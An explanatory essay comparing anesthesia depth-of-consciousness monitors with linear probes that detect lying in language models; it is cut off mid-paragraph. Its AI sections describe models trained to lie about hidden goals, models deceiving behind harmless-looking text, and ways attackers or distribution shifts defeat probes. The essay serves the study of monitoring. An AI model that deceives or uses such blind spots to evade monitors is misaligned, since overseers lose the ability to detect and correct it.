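# Why internal-state monitors for AI models may fail when the underlying mechanism changes

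## What do anesthesia monitors and AI deception probes have in common?

An internal-state monitor is a device or classifier that infers a hidden state, such as unconsciousness or lying, from signals inside a system rather than from its outward behavior. Since the 1990s, hospitals have used monitors that convert a patient's brain waves into a number for the depth of anesthesia. More recently, AI researchers have built deception probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes while processing text to score how likely the model is to be lying. Both kinds of monitor can work well under the conditions in which their makers fitted and tested them. It is less clear when they keep working, without refitting, if a different mechanism produces the hidden state. Anesthesiology has about thirty years of experience with this problem, compared with only a few for AI research.

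### How an anesthesia monitor gets its number

General anesthesia combines unconsciousness, loss of memory, suppressed reactions to injury and muscle relaxation. The muscle relaxation makes the unconsciousness hard to check, because a patient who wakes up may be unable to move. *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram* (He, Li and Wang, 2024) explains that with too little drug the patient may be aware of the operation, while too much impairs circulation and slows recovery. The anesthetist therefore has to judge whether a patient is conscious without relying on the patient to respond.

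An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed voltage of many neurons, which the skull and skin weaken to some tens of microvolts. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* (Al-Kadi, Reaz and Ali, 2013) sorts the waves by frequency into delta (up to 4 cycles a second, or hertz), theta (4 to 7), alpha (8 to 12), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (30 to 70). The recording also picks up eye movements, sweat, the heartbeat and nearby electrical equipment. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) explains that propofol and other GABAergic drugs, which act mainly by strengthening inhibition at the brain's GABA-A receptors, slow the waves in an orderly way as the dose rises. At high doses, the trace goes nearly flat between bursts of activity.

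Reading raw EEG takes time and training, so manufacturers condense it into a single number called a processed EEG index. The most widely used is the Bispectral Index (BIS), which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1996. It runs from 0 (no brain activity) to 100 (awake), and the recommended range for surgery is 40 to 60.

An appendix to *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, a volunteer study from the 1990s, describes how the developers built version 3.0 of the index. They assembled 1,223 stretches of EEG from 215 patients and volunteers, each 100 seconds long and each paired with a clinical rating of how sedated the person was at that moment. They computed a large set of candidate features from the recordings and kept three. One measures how consistently the very slow waves (below 1 hertz) relate to the very fast ones (40 to 47 hertz), one compares activity at 11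 to 20 hertz with activity at 40 to 47 hertz, and one measures how much of the trace is suppressed. A regression then supplied the weights:

index = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + a₃F₃ + c

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the features, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are their weights, and c is a constant. The developers fitted candidate formulas on a third of the cases, tested them on another third and held back the rest for a final evaluation.

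The weights are a trade secret. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to recover a later version of the formula from the recordings of 5,427 surgical patients. Their reconstruction was typically within about 4 points of the displayed value. It needed different weights for different parts of the scale, as well as a measure of electrical activity in the muscles. A sudden rise in that activity could push the index above 60 however deeply anesthetized the patient was.

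The volunteer study tested the index on 72 healthy people. Each received one drug in steps, while observers spoke to them, then shook them or squeezed the shoulder muscle, and noted when they responded. Anyone who did not respond to a spoken command counted as unconscious. For propofol, isoflurane and midazolam, all GABAergic, the relation between index and response was similar enough for the investigators to pool the data. In the pooled data, half the volunteers had stopped responding at an index of 65, and 95% at 51. The fourth drug, the opioid alfentanil, made nobody unconscious, so the investigators left it out of the pooled analysis. They concluded that the relation between the index and responsiveness was independent of the drug, but they had shown this only for three drugs that share a main mechanism.

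### How a deception probe gets its score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its dozens of layers computes a new list of numbers for every token, usually thousands long. These lists are the model's activations. Individual entries have no obvious meaning, but researchers found that a simple classifier can separate the activations for well-known true statements from those for false ones.

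A linear probe is about as simple as such a classifier gets. The researcher collects labelled examples, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one chosen layer. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

comes out high for one label and low for the other. (The x's are the activations, the w's the weights and b a constant.) Last, the researcher sets a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Apart from the number of terms this is the same formula as the one for BIS 3.0. The anesthesia developers chose three features in advance, whereas the probe's fitting procedure has thousands of numbers to draw on and can use any of them that happen to help.

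Developers and auditors want such probes partly because the model has already computed the activations, and taking a weighted sum of them uses almost no compute compared with having a second model read every output. They also want a check that depends less on the model's text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may produce harmless-looking text, including written reasoning, while it deceives.

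Training a lie detector requires examples of lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, that a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. Examples that certainly meet this definition are hard to find. The best-known method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, works around this shortage by using pairs of instructions.

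Natarajan and colleagues describe the procedure for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They start with about 200 simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They save the layer 20 activations for every token of the answer except the last five. Without those five, the example stops around "The blue whale is the", before it has become true or false. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

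Since the words are identical in both cases, the fitted weights can reflect only what the instruction did to the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this effect as the model's intent to deceive. A more cautious reading is that the probe separates the effects of two instructions. Across 2,000 probes that Natarajan's team trained with different settings, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts.

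### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a probe scores 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers, with these results at its threshold:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of lies that the probe flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared, here (40% + 98%) / 2 = 69%. Plain accuracy is 93%, but a probe that never flagged anything would score 91% on the same data, even though its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

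All of these depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (or AUC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Anesthesia researchers use a similar measure, the prediction probability, which equals the AUROC when there are only two states to tell apart. In the BIS volunteer study, it ranged from 0.885 for midazolam to 0.976 for propofol.

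A probe can have a high AUROC but only modest recall. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results for a probe on eight model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known fault, in this case a hidden goal that the model lies about. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 2% it caught a median of 40% of the lies, as shown in the table above. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, while anyone who has to deal with the alarms will insist on a strict one.

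It is also easy to set that threshold incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%, a drop caused by the threshold rather than the probe's weights.

### What the two monitors were fitted to

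Neither monitor measures the state its users care about. The developers of BIS fitted brain-wave features to sedation ratings, which depend on whether a person responds. But an unresponsive person can still be conscious. In the experiments behind *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers made healthy men unresponsive with propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine, or let them fall asleep, then woke them and immediately asked what they had been experiencing. Most had been experiencing something.

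*The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* (Wehrman, Schuller and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 70 volunteers and reconstructed BIS values from their EEG. Volunteers who had been unconscious averaged 68.1, while those who had been conscious but cut off from their surroundings, as in a dream, averaged 70.0. Individual values varied widely in both groups. This may not matter much for surgery, since a dreaming patient is unaware of the operation. But anesthetists most need to tell people who are still aware of their surroundings from everyone else, and the index misclassified 14% of cases on that task.

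The instruction-pair probe is trained with the instruction as the label. The researcher hopes that lying correlates with the instruction, but other things do too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes strongly track properties that correlate with truth in their training data, such as whether an answer complies with instructions or how likely the model was to produce it.

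A correlate may be all that a user needs. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can serve as one auditing tool among several even if they respond to misbehavior in general. The "strong hope" is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. BIS became accepted in operating rooms by meeting something like the weak hope. In both fields, though, a correlate's usefulness depends on whether it continues to track the state, and the data used to fit it can show this only for the conditions under which they were collected.

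Checking that a monitor's reading tracks the internal state is harder for AI models in one respect. An anesthetist can wake a volunteer and ask what they experienced, with no particular reason to expect a lie. But a researcher needs some way of detecting lies to establish that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and work around it by using models that state a belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers, which restricts the tests to lies that are visible in the reasoning.

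### What counts as a change of mechanism

A mechanism is the causal process that produces a state. In anesthesia, it depends mostly on which receptors a drug acts on. Propofol strengthens inhibition at GABA-A receptors, ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and dexmedetomidine activates alpha-2 receptors. All three can leave a patient unresponsive, but they change the EEG in different ways, so an index fitted to one drug's pattern may be inaccurate for another drug.

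For an AI model the route can change in three ways.

The same model may say something false because the prompt told it to, because it is under pressure to please or to reach a target, or because it is playing a character. Researchers have not settled whether all of these are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther persona's claims as lies, since they contradict what the model says by default and can mislead a user just as badly. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing such a role might sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case their definition does not apply.

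**How the model was trained.** Developers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on selected examples, until it lies without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to believe that the user is female. It chooses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Ordinary updates also change the model's weights, so a frozen probe, which is applied unchanged to the new version, may be using activations that no longer mean what they did. A refitted probe, which is trained again on the new version's activations, avoids this problem but requires new labelled data.

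Some probes detect harmful requests instead of lies. A user who wants forbidden help can ask for it outright, hide the request in a story, put it in code or spread it over a long conversation, and a probe trained on one of these methods may miss the others. An attacker who suspects that a probe is running also has good reason to look for wording that gets past it. Anesthesia has no real counterpart to this, because nobody chooses a drug to fool the monitor.

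## Why do anesthesia monitors misread patients under other classes of drug?

BIS depends heavily on how much fast electrical activity the forehead sensor picks up. Surgical doses of propofol, sevoflurane and other GABAergic drugs reduce that activity, so the index falls as patients become unresponsive. Ketamine makes patients unresponsive but increases fast activity, so the index stays high. Xenon and dexmedetomidine cause the opposite error. Patients who can respond to a voice may still have little fast activity, so their index is lower than that of an equally responsive patient on a GABAergic drug.

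### What BIS computes

The full formula is secret, but Lee and colleagues set out the usual account of the measurements that go into it.

The relative beta ratio compares the power (squared amplitude) of fast waves with that of medium ones:

relative beta ratio = log₁₀(power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)

The developers' own description of version 3.0 starts the fast band at 40 hertz, but later work generally uses 30. The ratio matters most in people who are awake or lightly sedated. For readings between 60 and 100, Lee and colleagues cite an approximation that another group had fitted to monitor data:

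index ≈ 95 + 20 × relative beta ratio

If the fast waves have a tenth of the power of the medium ones, the logarithm of the ratio, 0.1, is −1 and the index is about 75. Doubling the power of the fast waves alone raises the index to about 81. The rise is the same whether the patient is waking up, the drug produces fast waves, or a muscle under the sensor has tensed.

SynchFastSlow comes from the bispectrum, a calculation that picks out waves of different frequencies that keep in step with one another:

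SynchFastSlow = log₁₀(bispectrum at 40–47 Hz ÷ bispectrum at 0.5–47 Hz)

The bispectrum also grows with the power of the waves (McGuigan, Scott and colleagues, 2022, *Performance of the bispectral index and electroencephalograph derived parameters of anesthetic depth*). It is therefore not a pure measure of how strongly their phases are linked.

The burst suppression ratio is the percentage of the past minute in which the trace is nearly flat, below 5 microvolts. In Lee's reconstruction, the ratio determines the index once it passes about 50%. The index is then roughly 42 minus 0.42 times the ratio, so it reaches 0 when the trace is flat for the whole minute.

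This account turned out to be partly wrong. Earlier work had taken apart an A-2000 model of the monitor and recovered its machine code. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, ran EEG from 12 surgical patients through that code, traced what each part did and rewrote it in a readable language. The rewritten version matched the monitor almost exactly (a correlation of 0.997), and a simplified 64-line version came close (0.94). Connor concluded that the most important components rely on the low gamma band, and that the Bispectral Index does not appear to use the bispectrum at all. In a German review, *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie*, Lersch, Zingg and colleagues (2023) accept this and describe the index as mainly activity at 40 to 47 hertz plus burst suppression. In both the old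 and new accounts, the index depends heavily on fast waves.

The developers ranked candidate features by how well each predicted sedation level in a regression. They built trial formulas from those whose correlation with sedation level, alone or in pairs, exceeded 0.80. A feature could pass this test without any causal connection to consciousness, as long as it changed with sedation in their recordings.

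They also wanted a single number that worked for every drug, although several other groups had suggested that different drugs called for different EEG measurements. According to Lee and colleagues, the first version, from 1992, predicted whether patients would move when the surgeon cut, and its values were specific to each drug.

### The 1997 validation

The volunteer study, *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, tested that single number. Computer-controlled pumps raised propofol in steps until the volunteer lost consciousness, then lowered and raised it again so that each person crossed that threshold at least twice. Volunteers given isoflurane through a mask went through the same cycle. The investigators raised midazolam and the opioid alfentanil in three steps, then lowered them by one. At each step, they also showed the volunteer a picture or gave them a word, and asked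 about it after the session.

Under propofol, the index tracked responsiveness better than the drug's measured blood concentration did (correlations of 0.88 and 0.78, ignoring the sign). Memory failed before responsiveness did. Across the three GABAergic drugs, half the volunteers remembered nothing at an index of 86, and 95% remembered nothing at 64. Volunteers given alfentanil remembered the test item in 38 of 40 assessments.

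Surgical patients usually receive several drugs at once, and the investigators wrote that combinations would need their own tests. Version 3.0 was also fitted to recordings from 215 people, 70 of whom were in this study, so the fitting and test data overlapped. Because of this, the investigators compared it with version 2.5, which had run live during the sessions. Version 3.0 did not correlate significantly better with responsiveness, so the overlap probably did not inflate the results by much.

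The choice of drugs is a bigger limitation. The developers list propofol, isoflurane, midazolam and thiopental as the anesthetics in their database, with opioids and nitrous oxide as supplements. All four anesthetics are GABAergic. The list does not include ketamine, xenon or dexmedetomidine.

### Ketamine and nitrous oxide

Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors, through which neurons excite one another. Many of the neurons it quiets are inhibitory, so parts of the cortex become more active, in a disordered way. The EEG shows large theta waves and more beta and gamma activity than it does under GABAergic drugs at surgical depth.

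Matsushita, Oda and colleagues (2014), in *Change in auditory evoked potential index and bispectral index during induction*, compared ketamine with two GABAergic drugs, midazolam and thiopental, in 45 surgical patients. Fifteen patients received each drug until they no longer responded to speech and had lost the eyelash reflex. At that point BIS had fallen significantly with midazolam and thiopental, but with ketamine it was almost the same as when the patients were awake.

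All the patients then received propofol, an opioid and a muscle relaxant. Just before and just after the anesthetist inserted the breathing tube, the median reading in the ketamine group was 75, well above the surgical range. The relaxant should have removed most of the muscle signal by then, so the excess probably came from the brain. Readings from a different monitor, which measures the brain's response to clicks, fell in all three groups, although earlier work had found no change in such responses under ketamine.

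Anesthetists also give ketamine in small doses on top of another anesthetic. For *The effect of ketamine on depth of hypnosis indices* (2021), Schüler, Petersen and colleagues took EEG recordings from 27 cases of intravenous anesthesia in a randomized trial, where patients had received either no ketamine or one of two doses. They played the recordings back into BIS and two competing monitors, NeuroSENSE and Entropy. Ten minutes after induction, ketamine patients had higher readings than the control group on all three monitors. Both ketamine groups also had a larger share of readings above 60 than the control group.

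Ketamine did not change how well the three monitors agreed with one another, so a hospital that checked one against another would have found nothing wrong. The monitors use different algorithms, but all take their input from the same altered EEG.

According to studies that McGuigan and colleagues review, the index can also rise when ketamine is added to sevoflurane. Lersch and colleagues describe such a rise in a 51-year-old man having cataract surgery. His reading on a Narcotrend, another brand of monitor, fell from above 90 to below 20 after induction, a level corresponding to burst suppression. A dose of ketamine brought it back above 60. They judge that he was adequately anesthetized despite the high readings.

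Researchers have not fully agreed on the cause. Musizza and Ribaric (2010), in *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia*, suggest that BIS may have detected an unrelated drop in blood flow to the brain during the anesthesia. Their cited support is thin because it consists of a change in BIS in one patient during surgery on the aorta. Schüler and colleagues attribute the rise to extra beta and gamma power, which fits both ketamine's known effect on the EEG and what the index measures.

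If the anesthetist responds to the high number by adding propofol, the patient may get an overdose. Ignoring the number is also risky, because if it is already 75 while the patient is unresponsive, it has little room to rise when the patient really wakes up.

Nitrous oxide also acts largely on NMDA receptors and increases beta and gamma activity. At normal atmospheric pressure it is too weak to produce surgical anesthesia reliably on its own, so anesthetists use it as a supplement. McGuigan and colleagues report that it has little effect on BIS, alone or with other drugs, while Musizza and Ribaric call its effects varied and therefore unpredictable. Either way, the index may miss much of what nitrous oxide contributes, and a patient may be more deeply anesthetized than the index indicates. Including some nitrous oxide in the development database did not prevent this. It appeared there only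 as a supplement, so the developers probably had few recordings that could show its separate effect.

### Xenon

Xenon is the only inhaled drug that acts mainly outside the GABA system and can reliably produce surgical anesthesia at normal pressure. It is useful for testing a monitor because a trial can use it in place of sevoflurane and leave the rest of the anesthetic unchanged.

McGuigan and colleagues compared xenon with sevoflurane in 24 patients in Melbourne, all aged 50 or over and having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. They randomly assigned 12 patients to each gas. One patient in the sevoflurane group withdrew, and one in the xenon group received sevoflurane because the xenon equipment failed, which left 11 patients on xenon and 12 on sevoflurane. Everyone received propofol at the start and an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and nobody received a muscle relaxant. BIS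 readings did not differ significantly between the groups during the procedure.

At the end, the anesthetist turned off the gas and the remifentanil. A researcher who did not know which gas the patient had received then said the patient's name and "open your eyes" every 30 seconds, and another, also blinded, noted the index at set points. These are the medians, with the range of the middle half of patients in brackets:

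| Stage of waking | Xenon | Sevoflurane |
|---|---|---|
| First response to voice | 44 (34–64) | 65.5 (55–78) |
| Eyes open | 55 (34–64) | 74 (57–83) |
| Airway device removed | 81 (41–81) | 85.5 (80–90) |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.03). Half of the xenon patients responded to a voice with the index at 44 or lower, and about a quarter did so at 34 or lower, which is below the range recommended for surgery. None of the patients the team later reached by telephone remembered anything from before they woke up.

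To find out why the readings were low, the team used a separate EEG recording to compute the measurements BIS is thought to use. In the sevoflurane group, the relative beta ratio rose during the second half of waking and was significantly higher at eye opening than when the gas was turned off (p = 0.014). SynchFastSlow rose just before eye opening. In the xenon group, neither measurement changed significantly (p = 0.41 for the relative beta ratio). The xenon patients appear to have woken up without the increase in fast activity that normally raises the index. Two other EEG measurements, which BIS is not thought to use, rose in both groups, so the xenon recordings did contain signs of waking.

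A delay in the display could also explain part of the gap. BIS may average over as much as a minute of EEG, and the xenon patients woke up about twice as fast, taking 5.4 minutes on average instead of 11.0. A lagging number would therefore be too low in the xenon group even if the index worked equally well for both gases. The team replies that the relative beta ratio did not change during xenon emergence, so a faster display would not have helped. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since it relies on finding no significant change in 11 people.

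McGuigan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed real changes of this kind, because they chose their sample size for a related study of biomarkers. They call their results hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. Their explanation also relies on the older account of the algorithm, which Connor's paper revised two months later.

Earlier studies give the main finding some support. Of three that compared the two gases, two found significantly lower readings during emergence from xenon and one found no significant difference. All three used the muscle relaxant rocuronium, which may lower the index by itself. The Melbourne trial removed that complication.

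Xenon does not lower BIS in everyone. *Unreasonably Low Bispectral Index Values*, a case report, describes a volunteer whose BIS rose while xenon sedated them. The volunteer's readings were unusually low before they received xenon, and neurologists later diagnosed an inherited low-voltage EEG, a harmless variation that occurs in 5 to 10% of people. The developers had fitted BIS to people with normal EEGs.

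### Dexmedetomidine

Dexmedetomidine activates alpha-2 receptors and produces a state that resembles non-REM sleep, with spindles, which are bursts of waves at 12 to 16 hertz. In *Different effects of propofol and dexmedetomidine sedation on electroencephalogram patterns*, Xi, Sun and colleagues (2018) gave both drugs to ten healthy men aged 23 to 30, two weeks apart and in random order. They adjusted the dose of each drug until the man reached a set level on a behavioral scale. Two men did not reach deep sedation on dexmedetomidine at a dose the researchers considered safe, which left eight for the analysis.

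The index started in the high 80s on both drugs. At moderate sedation, when the men responded only if someone said their name loudly or repeatedly, it averaged 65.6 with dexmedetomidine and 73.6 with propofol. At deep sedation, when they did not respond to mild prodding or shaking, it averaged 43.8 with dexmedetomidine and 53.6 with propofol.

Propofol and dexmedetomidine both increased slow delta waves. But at moderate sedation, propofol increased beta and gamma power across the scalp, while dexmedetomidine reduced it. An index that treats this fast activity as a sign of wakefulness will therefore be lower for people on dexmedetomidine than for equally responsive people on propofol.

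The gap of 8 to 10 points is small compared with the error with ketamine, and it was measured in only eight young men, but it matters because it falls near the point where people stop responding. In the 1997 study, half the volunteers had stopped responding at an index of 65. Xi's volunteers averaged about the same on dexmedetomidine while they could still answer to their names. An anesthetist who applied the GABAergic scale to them would think they were closer to unconsciousness than they were, and might cut the dose.

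Some researchers exclude ketamine and dexmedetomidine from studies that rely on the bispectral index (BIS). *Neuromonitoring depth of anesthesia and its association with postoperative delirium* excluded ketamine because it makes BIS readings falsely high, and dexmedetomidine because its delta waves make the readings unreliable.

### Muscle relaxants in awake volunteers

Muscle relaxants block signals from nerves to muscles but leave consciousness intact, so a brain monitor should not react to them. In 2003, three researchers tested this by paralyzing themselves without anesthetic. Their lowest BIS readings ranged from 9 to 64, according to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*. They used an early version of BIS and did not record the raw EEG, so they could not check whether their brain waves had changed.

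Schuller and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers who worked in anesthesia. Each received two muscle relaxants, first succinylcholine and later rocuronium. An inflated cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, and the volunteers used that hand to show they were awake. BIS dropped to around 80 almost at once and fell sharply again several minutes later. The lowest readings on the two versions of the monitor were 44 and 47. Some volunteers spent several minutes below 60, and the index returned to normal only after they could move again.

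*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports higher typical readings, with a median of 66 after succinylcholine and 73 after rocuronium. The raw EEG lost the traces of muscle activity and eye movements but otherwise did not change. BIS evidently needs some muscle activity as well as a waking EEG to show that a person is awake.

Connor's analysis helps to explain why BIS rises so strongly with muscle activity and falls with relaxants. Lersch and colleagues attribute this to the forehead muscles, which produce electrical activity in the same fast band that the index relies on. In the 1997 study, where nobody received a relaxant, muscle activity may even have helped the index separate responsive volunteers from unresponsive ones.

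At least one other brand has the same problem. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery played the 2015 recordings into the Entropy monitor, and its readings fell much as those of BIS had (*Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, 2023). Patients who have had a muscle relaxant are the ones who most need a monitor.

### The two directions of error

| Drug | Main target | Fast activity | Reads awake, patient is unresponsive | Reads deep, patient can respond |
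|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine alone | NMDA receptors | Increases | No significant fall at loss of response | |
| Ketamine added to a GABAergic drug | NMDA and GABA-A receptors | Increases | Index rises, with more readings above 60 | |
| Nitrous oxide | NMDA receptors | Increases | Little or unpredictable change as the drug takes effect | |
| Xenon | NMDA receptors | Stays low during waking | | Median of 44 at first response to voice |
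| Dexmedetomidine | Alpha-2 receptors | Decreases | | Average of 65.6 while responding to a loud voice, 8 points below propofol |
| Muscle relaxant alone | Junction of nerve and muscle | Muscle signal disappears | | As low as 44 in fully awake volunteers |

Errors in the last column are more dangerous. Manufacturers originally designed these monitors to reduce the number of patients who are aware during surgery, but a reading of 44 gives the anesthetist no reason to suspect that the patient is aware.

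The table also shows that the receptor a drug acts on does not alone determine the direction of the error. Ketamine and xenon both act largely on NMDA receptors, yet BIS tends to be too high with ketamine and too low with xenon. A drug's effect on the EEG is a better guide to that direction.

### Differences among GABAergic drugs

BIS does not behave identically even within the class of drugs that its developers used. In the 1997 study, half the volunteers on midazolam had lost consciousness at an index of 70, compared with 65 in the pooled data. An earlier study of patients who had midazolam together with a regional nerve block put the figure at 79. The 1997 investigators thought that the block might have dulled sensation, or that they had been able to speak more loudly than staff can during an operation. So for a single drug, the setting and the manner of testing may shift the scale by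 9 points, about as much as the gap between dexmedetomidine and propofol. (Xi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same men in the same way on both drugs.)

In 2001, *Bispectral Index Monitoring during Sedation* compared sevoflurane, midazolam and propofol in 66 patients having surgery under local or regional anesthesia. BIS averaged 86 (SD 10) in patients who responded to a voice and 74 (SD 14) in those who did not, so the two groups overlapped widely. Most of the 1997 volunteers were still responding at a BIS of 74. The investigators concluded that the relation between BIS and sedation might depend on the drug after all.

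Equal readings can also hide differences outside the brain. In *Counting the waves*, Schuller gives the example of propofol and sevoflurane. At doses high enough to flatten half of the EEG, the two drugs produce similar brain-wave patterns but affect the rest of the body differently.

These differences make BIS less precise with GABAergic drugs, but with ketamine the index may not fall at all when the patient stops responding.

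### Whether the errors were predictable

Clinicians had to discover each failure by experience because the algorithm was secret, according to a 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. Connor's analysis came 26 years after US regulators approved BIS. Anyone who had known how much weight the index gives to activity at 40 to 47 hertz could have predicted that ketamine and tense muscles would raise it.

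Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The developers had named that frequency band in their 1997 appendix, so outside researchers knew roughly where to look even without the weights. Predicting the error with xenon would have required EEG recordings of people waking from xenon as well as the full formula, because BIS looked normal during the operation and went wrong only as patients woke up.

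## What did anesthesiology do about it, and did it work?

Anesthesiology has several partial remedies, but no single number that works for every drug. Anesthetists can learn to read the EEG itself, taking into account which drug they gave. Researchers have trained classifiers on more kinds of drugs, which helps with the drugs included in the training data. For inhaled anesthetics, an alarm based on the amount of anesthetic gas in the patient's breath appears to prevent awareness at least as well as BIS does. Better tests of consciousness suggest that some high readings under ketamine are less wrong than they look.

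### Reading the EEG with the drug in mind

In *Clinical Electroencephalography for Anesthesiologists* (2015), Purdon, Sampson and colleagues rejected a single scale for every drug and proposed that anesthetists look at the brain waves directly. Each drug acts on particular receptors and circuits and produces a recognizable pattern. A trained person can see it in the raw trace or in a spectrogram, which shows the EEG's power at each frequency over time.

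Propofol and sevoflurane produce slow waves and strong alpha waves at the front of the head. Dexmedetomidine produces slow waves and sleep spindles. Akeju and colleagues (2014) found that slow waves were up to four times larger during unconsciousness from propofol than during sedation with dexmedetomidine, and that propofol's alpha waves were more closely synchronized. After a large, rapid dose of ketamine, slow waves alternate with bursts of gamma activity at about 27 to 40 hertz.

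This method works because the anesthetist knows which drug the patient received. In *Machine learning of EEG spectra classifies unconsciousness during GABAergic anesthesia*, Abel, Badgeley and colleagues (2021) explain that slow waves indicate profound unconsciousness in a patient on propofol but only sedation in a patient on dexmedetomidine. BIS receives the EEG but not the name of the drug, so it can't apply a different rule to each drug. Age matters in a similar way, since power in the upper part of the 10–20 hertz range suggests sedation in an adult but unconsciousness in a young child.

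Most surgical patients receive several drugs, and mixtures are harder to read. When an anesthetist adds ketamine to a steady dose of propofol, the alpha peak moves up by about 5 hertz and fast activity increases, even though the patient may be more deeply anesthetized. Chauhan and Khan recommend identifying the drug mainly responsible for unconsciousness and judging depth by that drug. They also warn against relying too much on ketamine's burst pattern, since patients can remain unresponsive after it fades. In frail older patients, the alpha and slow waves that anesthetists look for are already weaker.

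Training courses now teach this approach. *Introducing the Safe Brain Initiative's EEG boot camp for anaesthesia* (2025) describes a course that covers the effects of GABAergic and non-GABAergic drugs on the EEG and the indices. The learning outcomes in *Consensus document on electroencephalography education in anaesthesiology* (2026) include identifying how different anesthetics change the raw EEG. But OpenAnesthesia's teaching summary *EEG Monitoring and Anesthesia* (2025) still calls the skill "essential yet underused".

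There is little evidence on whether patients do better when anesthetists read the raw EEG. Two large trials, ENGAGES and ENGAGES-Canada, tested whether EEG guidance reduces delirium after surgery, but the anesthetists aimed for index values. According to OpenAnesthesia, patients in the guided groups received less anesthetic and had no less delirium. Chauhan and Khan describe a step-by-step method for reading the EEG under ketamine, but acknowledge that no prospective trial has tested whether it improves outcomes.

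### Classifiers tested across drugs

Abel and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on one drug works on another with the same mechanism. They gave ten healthy volunteers rising and then falling doses of propofol while playing a click or a word every four seconds. The volunteers pressed a button to show which they had heard, and the researchers counted those who stopped responding as unconscious. The team divided the EEG from one forehead electrode into two-second segments and measured each segment's power at frequencies from 0 to 50 hertz. They trained logistic regressions on data from seven of the volunteers.

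The simplest version was a weighted sum of those powers, much like a linear probe. Another first condensed the spectrum into three numbers. The third condensed it into one and also took account of the preceding seconds, since people rarely switch between consciousness and unconsciousness from one moment to the next.

The team tested all three versions on the remaining volunteers and on surgical patients, whose recordings came from different equipment. The ranges below cover the three versions:

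| Tested on | People | Median AUC | Median accuracy at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol volunteers | 3 | 0.99 | 91–94% |
| Propofol patients | 27 | 0.95–0.98 | 93–95% |
| Sevoflurane patients | 17 | 0.88–0.92 | 77–85% |

The ranking of conscious and unconscious moments carried over to sevoflurane better than the threshold did. Choosing the best threshold for each patient afterward improved the worst cases, but this requires knowing when the patient was conscious, which is what the monitor is supposed to determine.

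The surgical test was also fairly easy, because Abel's team left out the period between the first dose and surgery. They labeled everything before the dose as conscious and everything during surgery as unconscious. Some of these labels were probably wrong, because one patient seems to have been sedated but still minimally conscious more than ten minutes into the procedure. The classifiers also sometimes labeled burst suppression, a very deep state, as conscious. A flat trace lacks the slow and alpha waves they used to detect unconsciousness, so they could fail even on a familiar drug if the dose was high enough.

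None of this shows how the classifiers would perform with a non-GABAergic drug. The team excluded patients whose main anesthetic was ketamine because it is known to affect the spectrum very differently. They recommend separate algorithms for each class of anesthetic.

Kashkooli, Polk and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier with ketamine in *Improved tracking of sevoflurane anesthetic states with drug-specific machine learning models*. On one visit, twelve healthy volunteers breathed sevoflurane at 1.1%, which the team counted as sedation, and then at 2.1% and 2.8%, which it counted as general anesthesia. On another visit, the same volunteers breathed 2.1% sevoflurane and then received a dose of ketamine as well. The classifier compared each four-second piece of EEG with the six most similar pieces in its training data and chose the most probable state. The team always tested it on a volunteer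 whose recordings were not in the training data.

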